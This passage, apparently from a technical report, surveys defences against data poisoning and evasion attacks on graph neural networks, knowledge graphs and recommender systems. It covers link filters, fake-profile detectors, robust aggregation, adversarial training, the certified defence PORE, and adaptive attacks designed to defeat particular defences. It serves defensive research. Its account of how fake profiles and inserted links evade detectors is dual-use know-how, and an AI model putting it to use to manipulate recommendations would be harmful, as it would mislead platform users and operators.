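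With five deletions per node on the PubMed graph, the method lowered the target by an average of 77 places in one retrieval model and 81 in another. Nettack, which selects its changes using a simplified surrogate model, lowered it by 14 places in the first model and raised it by 30 in the second. Deleting links to neighbours with few links of their own worked better than Nettack in both models, lowering the target by 28 and 25 places.

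Hosseini and colleagues conclude that a linear surrogate misses the complexity of modern graph neural networks. But Nettack was designed to make a model misclassify nodes, and in this experiment it had to lower their rank. VIKING, another attack in the comparison, did badly even with full access to the model, so the mismatch of goals may matter more than the surrogate. The experiment also changes only the input graph of an already trained model, so by this report's definitions it tests evasion, although the paper's title contains the word "poisoning".

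The score-based test in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* has the same limit. With a few hundred queries per node and no gradients, the search achieved 73% to 83% of the success of an attacker with full access. But it changed the embeddings the model receives, and an outsider could normally change only the text or links from which the system computes them.

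## Detecting poisoned data and limiting its effect

Platform operators rarely know which attack to expect or whether one has already happened. The simplest defense is to look for suspicious data and delete it before training.

### Odd links and false triples

Attackers often link nodes that have little in common, so one common filter deletes links between dissimilar nodes. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) tested such a filter, Jaccard-GCN, as one of seven defences in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* It measures similarity by dividing the number of features that two nodes share by the number that at least one of them has. If two papers contain 20 listed words each and share one, their similarity is 1/39, or about 0.03, so a filter with a threshold of 0.05 would delete a citation between them.

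Rare but true links can look as odd as false ones. In the co-author network from an earlier section, 3.6% of the real links crossed between two fields, as did 39 of the 40 links that an optimiser ranked highest for insertion. Suppose such a network has 5,000 real links and the attacker adds those 40. A filter that deletes every cross-field link would remove 39 inserted links and 180 real ones. This might do little harm to a model that classifies researchers by field, but a link predictor would have no examples left of collaboration between fields and would probably stop suggesting any.

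Filtering can help the attacker. In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a recommender defence that drops user-item links when the user's and item's embeddings don't match well. With LightGCN on Yelp data, the defence cut the share of users who saw an item promoted by random fake profiles from 0.38% to 0.06%, but raised it from 1.8% to 6.0% when the attack used Tang, Wen and Wang's optimised profiles. This is possibly because the optimised profiles' embeddings match those of their linked items better than some real users' embeddings do.

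A detector for a knowledge graph can also use logical rules. *Biomedical Knowledge Graph Refinement with Embedding and Logic Rules* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2020) combines an embedding model with rules that support or contradict a triple. Under one rule, if a gene produces a protein that interacts with a second protein, the gene probably doesn't produce the second protein, so a triple stating that it does is suspect. The rules and the embedding model alternately correct each other during training.

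The method was tested on part of a COVID-19 knowledge graph, using 5,000 true triples and 5,000 random false ones. It found 29% of the false triples, and 75% of the triples it flagged were false. These figures imply that it also flagged about 10% of the true triples. If 1% of the graph's 376,505 triples were false, the method would flag about 36,000 true triples and only about 1,100 false ones. An attacker's triples would probably be harder to detect than random ones.

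The comparison with other methods is unreliable. On a smaller, hand-checked test, the published figures for TransE imply that it flagged 93 of 103 true triples and 6 of 97 false ones. Reversing its answers would beat the new method by a wide margin. On the larger test, TransE's figures imply more false alarms than there were true triples, which is impossible.

### Fake profiles

Older detectors of fake users look for unusual ratings, users who resemble each other too closely, or groups that rate the same items. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also checks what the items are. Its first stage flags users who are very similar to someone else or whose histories contain many unpopular items. A language model then uses the titles and descriptions of the items in each flagged user's history to assess whether a real person would have chosen them. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained a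 small model for this task, with a larger penalty for missing a fake user than for labelling a real one as fake.

The detection method was tested on six attacks, with LightGCN as the victim model and a stated budget of 1% fake users. The table gives the average share of fake users detected, followed by the share of real users wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Films | News | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
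| PCA-VarSelect (unusual similarity) | 21% / 16.8% | 34% / 44.2% | 26% / 31.7% |
| GAGE (groups) | 40% / 24.9% | 83% / 5.3% | 89% / 6.5% |
| DGA-MFCA (coordinated behaviour) | 59% / 10.1% | 81% / 17.1% | 65% / 7.7% |
| CBS (spreads suspicion between users) | 95% / 1.6% | 86% / 1.7% | 77% / 1.8% |
| Large language model, no extra training | 93% / 0.7% | 86% / 1.0% | 92% / 2.3% |
| SemanticShield | 100% / 0.07% | 99.4% / 0.24% | 99.7% / 0.51% |

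Simple detectors work less well when fake profiles resemble ordinary users. On the film data, PCA-VarSelect caught 53% of random fake profiles and 75% of those padded with popular items, but none from the four newer attacks. When Xie and colleagues plotted users' embeddings, the fake users from an ordinary gradient attack formed tight clusters, while those from SharpAP were scattered among the real users.

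SemanticShield's results are impressive, but each test was small. Its detection rates are all multiples of 1/60, so each attack probably used 60 fake users. Catching all 60 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 94%. The model had also trained on examples of the same six attacks. It did nearly as well on two attacks it had not seen, catching 97% to 100% of their fake users, but neither was designed to fool a detector that reads item descriptions.

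Removing the flagged users barely changed accuracy. On the film data, LightGCN's ordinary hit ratio was 34.7% with clean data, 34.3% under attack and 34.5% after SemanticShield's removals. The attacks hardly lowered this ratio, so it can't be used to judge how much of the promotion the detector prevented.

### When most flagged accounts are real

If fake users are rare, a detector with a low false alarm rate can still flag mostly real users. Suppose a platform has a million users and 0.1% of them are fake, the larger of the two attack budgets that Mao and colleagues tested. A detector that catches 99% of fake users and wrongly flags 1% of real ones will flag 990 fake accounts and 9,990 real ones, so about nine in ten flagged accounts belong to real people. If 1% of users were fake, as in most attack studies, half of the flagged accounts would belong to real people.

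The next table applies the same calculation to some of the measured rates.

| Detector and data | Fake accounts flagged | Real accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| CBS, films | 950 | 15,900 | 94% |
| SemanticShield, clothing | 997 | 5,100 | 84% |
| SemanticShield, films | 1,000 | 700 | 41% |

The harm from wrongly flagging genuine customers depends on what the platform does with flagged accounts. Banning 9,990 customers to stop 990 fake accounts would be hard to defend. Leaving their data out of training is milder, and losing a random 1% of users would hardly affect a large model. But detectors don't flag users at random. For example, a filter that flags people for buying unpopular items removes the users whose tastes the model knows least about, along with some of the few links those items have. In *Securing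 Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) say that defences which clean the data inevitably exclude some normal samples.

A second check on the flagged accounts can reduce the harm, especially if it uses different evidence. Platforms hold information that benchmark datasets lack, such as registration records. Mao and colleagues point out that using only a few fake accounts is not enough to evade a platform's bot detection. If a second check confirmed 5% of the real accounts and 90% of the fake ones as fake, the 10,980 flagged accounts in the example would shrink to about 1,390, of which 36% would be real.

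### Giving doubtful links less influence

A defence can keep suspicious links and limit their effect during training instead of deleting them. GNNGuard, another of the seven defences, compares the embeddings of linked nodes at each layer of a graph neural network and gives a link less weight if they differ. Most networks combine a node's neighbours using a weighted average, which one extreme neighbour can shift a lot. Soft-Median-GDC instead uses an approximation of the median, which is smooth because training needs a gradient. If four neighbours have the values 1, 1, 2 and 2 and an attacker adds one with the value 20, the average rises from 1.5 to 5.2, while the median rises only from 1.5 to 2.

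Low-rank smoothing, used by SVD-GCN, rebuilds the adjacency matrix from its largest singular components and discards the rest. It was designed to counter Nettack, whose changes mostly affected the smaller components. Smoothing would remove scattered links first, but it might keep a dense block of inserted links like the one in the earlier example. DeepWalk's embeddings already smooth the graph in a similar way, but they were still vulnerable to well-chosen insertions.

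A third method, ProGNN, learns a corrected graph together with the model. It adjusts the link weights so that the graph stays close to the original but has fewer links, a lower rank and more similar neighbours.

These methods were built for node classification and are harder to apply to link prediction, where each link is both a route for information and a training example. If a defence reduces a link's weight in the network but leaves it in the training loss, the model still learns to reproduce it. If the link is removed from both, the model may learn that unusual pairs are never linked.

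*A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) describes a defense for link prediction that treats the problem as a game. The defender moves first, choosing which links to protect without knowing exactly what kind of attacker will respond. This suits an operator who can verify a limited number of links, since it doesn't delete any.

### Adversarial training for recommenders

Adversarial training prepares a model for small changes in its own parameters. The best-known version for recommenders, Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), minimises

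$$L(\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta+\delta)$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss, $\theta$ contains the user and item embeddings, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. At each step, the program finds the small shift $\delta$ that would most increase the loss, then trains the model to do well both with and without it. SharpAP uses the same kind of worst-case shift to strengthen an attack.

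Zhang, Sun and colleagues noticed that attacks reach only a minority of users, mostly those whose histories the model already fits closely. A model that has learned a user's habits in detail is more likely to have learned the attacker's false associations too. Their method, VAT, therefore aims to use larger shifts for well-fitted users and smaller ones for everybody else. It multiplies the maximum shift by

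$$g_u=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar L}{L_u-\bar L}\right)$$

where $L_u$ is the user's loss, $\bar L$ is the average loss, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. As printed, this formula does the reverse of what the paper describes. A user with half the average loss gets $\sigma(-2)=0.12$, and one with twice the average gets $\sigma(1)=0.73$. Changing the sign would give 0.88 and 0.27, which is probably what was intended.

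The table shows the average share of users who had a promoted item in their top 50 under Tang, Wen and Wang's attack, with 1% fake users. Before the attack, these items were in no user's top 50.

| Model and data | No defence | APR | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, Gowalla | 0.25% | 0.26% | 0.10% |
| LightGCN, Gowalla | 0.72% | 0.66% | 0.46% |
| Matrix factorisation, Yelp | 0.15% | 0.10% | 0.09% |
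| LightGCN, Yelp | 1.76% | 1.14% | 0.93% |

VAT reduced the attack's success in every row but never eliminated it. In the last row, the number of people who saw each promoted item fell from about 560 to 290. VAT did not reduce accuracy. On clean Gowalla data, it raised the hit ratio of matrix factorisation from 11.4% to 13.4%. APR alone raised it to 13.1%, so most of the gain comes from adversarial training in general, which reduces overfitting.

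Stronger attacks can cancel out this protection. Xie and colleagues tested three defences on MovieLens: one that removes suspicious users, one that adds artificial users to make the model more robust, and PamaCF, which like VAT adjusts the shift for each user. When the victim model was BPR, PamaCF reduced SharpAP's top-ten hit ratio from 1.81% to 1.46%, which was still higher than the 1.25% that the older attack, RevAdv, achieved with no defence. The same was true for LightGCN, where SharpAP achieved 2.16% against PamaCF and RevAdv achieved 1.86% with no defence.

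PamaCF did better against the attack that promoted items to women but not to men. On BPR, it cut the gap between the groups under SharpAP from 3.6 percentage points to 2.3. This 1.3-point reduction is about half of what the attack had added, assuming the defence would leave the clean model's gap of 1.1 points unchanged.

### A limit that no fake profile can break

All the defences above may fail against an untried attack. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, sought a limit on fake users' influence that holds whatever ratings they enter. PORE trains many recommenders, each on the data of a few randomly chosen users, so fake users can't influence the ones trained without them. It then recommends the items that get the most votes from these recommenders.

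Suppose a platform has ten real users and trains a separate model on each possible pair of them. Ann belongs to nine pairs, so nine models recommend an item to her. Six choose item A, two choose B and one chooses C, so the platform shows her A. If an attacker adds a fake user, those nine models vote as before, but Ann and the fake user form a tenth pair. In the worst case, that pair's model votes for B. Three fake users can give B at most five votes, so A still wins with six. Four could produce a tie. Ann's recommendation is therefore safe against any three fake users, even if the attacker knows the whole system.

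For samples of $s$ users out of $n$, let $p_i$ be the share of all the models that recommend item $i$ to a given user. With $e$ fake users, item $i$ is certain to stay ahead of item $j$ if

$$p_i>p_j+\frac{s}{n+e}\cdot\frac{\binom{n+e}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}-\frac{s}{n}$$

The last two terms add up to the number of new votes the attacker might control, divided by the original number of models. The example has 45 pairs, and with three fake users the condition is $6/45>2/45+3/45$. For a list of $N$ items, PORE finds the largest number $r$ of items that must remain in the list. This calculation also uses the fact that an attacker who wants to displace several items has to divide the new votes among their replacements.

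Real datasets have far too many possible samples to train a model on each, so Jia, Liu and colleagues train 100,000 models and estimate the vote shares from those. They allow for enough error in the estimates to be 99.9% confident that all of the guarantees hold at once. By default, each sample contains 200 of the 943 users in a small MovieLens dataset, or 500 of the 6,040 in a larger one.

The guarantee weakens quickly as fake users are added, because each one gets into many samples. In the larger dataset, a single fake user would be in the training data of about 8% of the models that serve a given person, and eight would reach about half of them. With 60 fake users, the 1% budget common in attack studies, more than 99% of those models would include at least one. The attacker could then outvote every clean recommendation, so the guaranteed number of items would be zero. Reducing the sample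 size to 50 users would limit the reach of 60 fake users to about 38% of the models, but each model would have much less data to learn from.

Without an attack, voting loses little accuracy. On the larger dataset, the share of the top ten recommendations that users had chosen fell from 27.0% to 26.3% for an item-based recommender and rose from 32.4% to 36.3% for BPR. But these comparisons used samples of 1,000 users, while the default for the guarantees was 500. A study of the trade-off should report accuracy and guarantees for the same sample size. The extra computation is a greater drawback, since the platform has to train thousands of models instead of one.

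PORE covers only untargeted attacks. If it guarantees that nine of a user's ten recommendations will survive, the attacker's product can still take the tenth place. Jia, Liu and colleagues leave to future work a limit on how many people could see a promoted item. Their calculation also starts from clean ratings, which an operator who has already been attacked may not have. The guarantee covers fake users who rate every film in the dataset, which would be easy to detect. They suggest that it could be stronger if it assumed a limit on how many items each account can rate.

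### Attackers who know about the defence

Most defences other than PORE are supported only by experiments, which often use attacks designed for an undefended model. These experiments show that a defence stops attackers who don't know about it, but an attacker who does know can avoid links that a filter would delete, or include the defence in the model used to plan the attack.

Mujkanovic and colleagues measured how much more effective attacks are when designed for a specific defence. They sorted 49 published defences for graph neural networks into categories and chose seven popular ones before running any experiments. They then designed an attack for each, with full knowledge of the model and data, and compared it with attacks planned on an ordinary graph neural network. They tested both poisoning and evasion attacks on node classification, using the Cora-ML and Citeseer datasets. For attacks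 on the whole graph, they mainly measured how far accuracy stayed above that of a model that ignores the links, added up over a range of attack budgets.

The informed attacks lowered the measured robustness by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended network. SVD-GCN fell below 24% accuracy on Cora-ML when the attack could change only 2% of the links. A first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop, and one on SVD-GCN took three days. GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage, but a smaller one than their original papers reported. The more accurate models also tended to be more robust, so robustness did not require sacrificing accuracy on clean data.

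Recommender studies may have the same problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that existing attacks look weak partly because they are optimised against undefended models. Their own attack became more effective when they modelled attack and defence as a game.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) takes the view that real attackers seldom know so much, and tests nine defended models in a setting where neither side knows the other's model or strategy. It also compares two versions of a general gradient attack, one adapted to the defended model and one planned on a fixed surrogate, and finds only marginal differences. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the benchmark leaves out attacks designed around the weak point of a particular defence, like those that defeated SVD-GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that a real attacker is unlikely to have perfect knowledge,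 but argue that a defence that survives the strongest attack probably has fewer weaknesses left. Operators also can't count on keeping a published defence secret.

Another reply is that some defences hold up. Zhang, Sun and colleagues adapted one attack to the defence VAT and tested it on matrix factorisation with the Gowalla data. The adapted attack's hit ratio was 0.033%, compared with 0.028% for the version not adapted to VAT and 0.201% with no defence. The difference between the two versions is within the variation between runs. They couldn't adapt Tang, Wen and Wang's attack, which had been more successful against VAT in the ordinary tests, so the most important case is untested.

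*RGDM* (2026) reports a similar result for graphs. It generates additional graph structure to strengthen an existing defence, SG-GSR. In one test, an attacker who knew the procedure changed the graph after this step, and SG-GSR still did significantly better with the additional structure than without it on every dataset. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness to the tested attacks at one budget, not as a guarantee. A real poisoner would also have to change the graph before the generation step, so the test doesn't show whether poisoned input can mislead the generator.

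Developers who don't want to design their own attack can use the graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues poisoned. *GPromptShield* (2026) tests its defence on this collection, which it describes as about 2,700 graphs with budgets of up to 15%. A defence that fails on any of these graphs is not robust, but passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the collection has no graphs designed to defeat a new defence. SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test if the collection had not included the graphs designed to defeat it.
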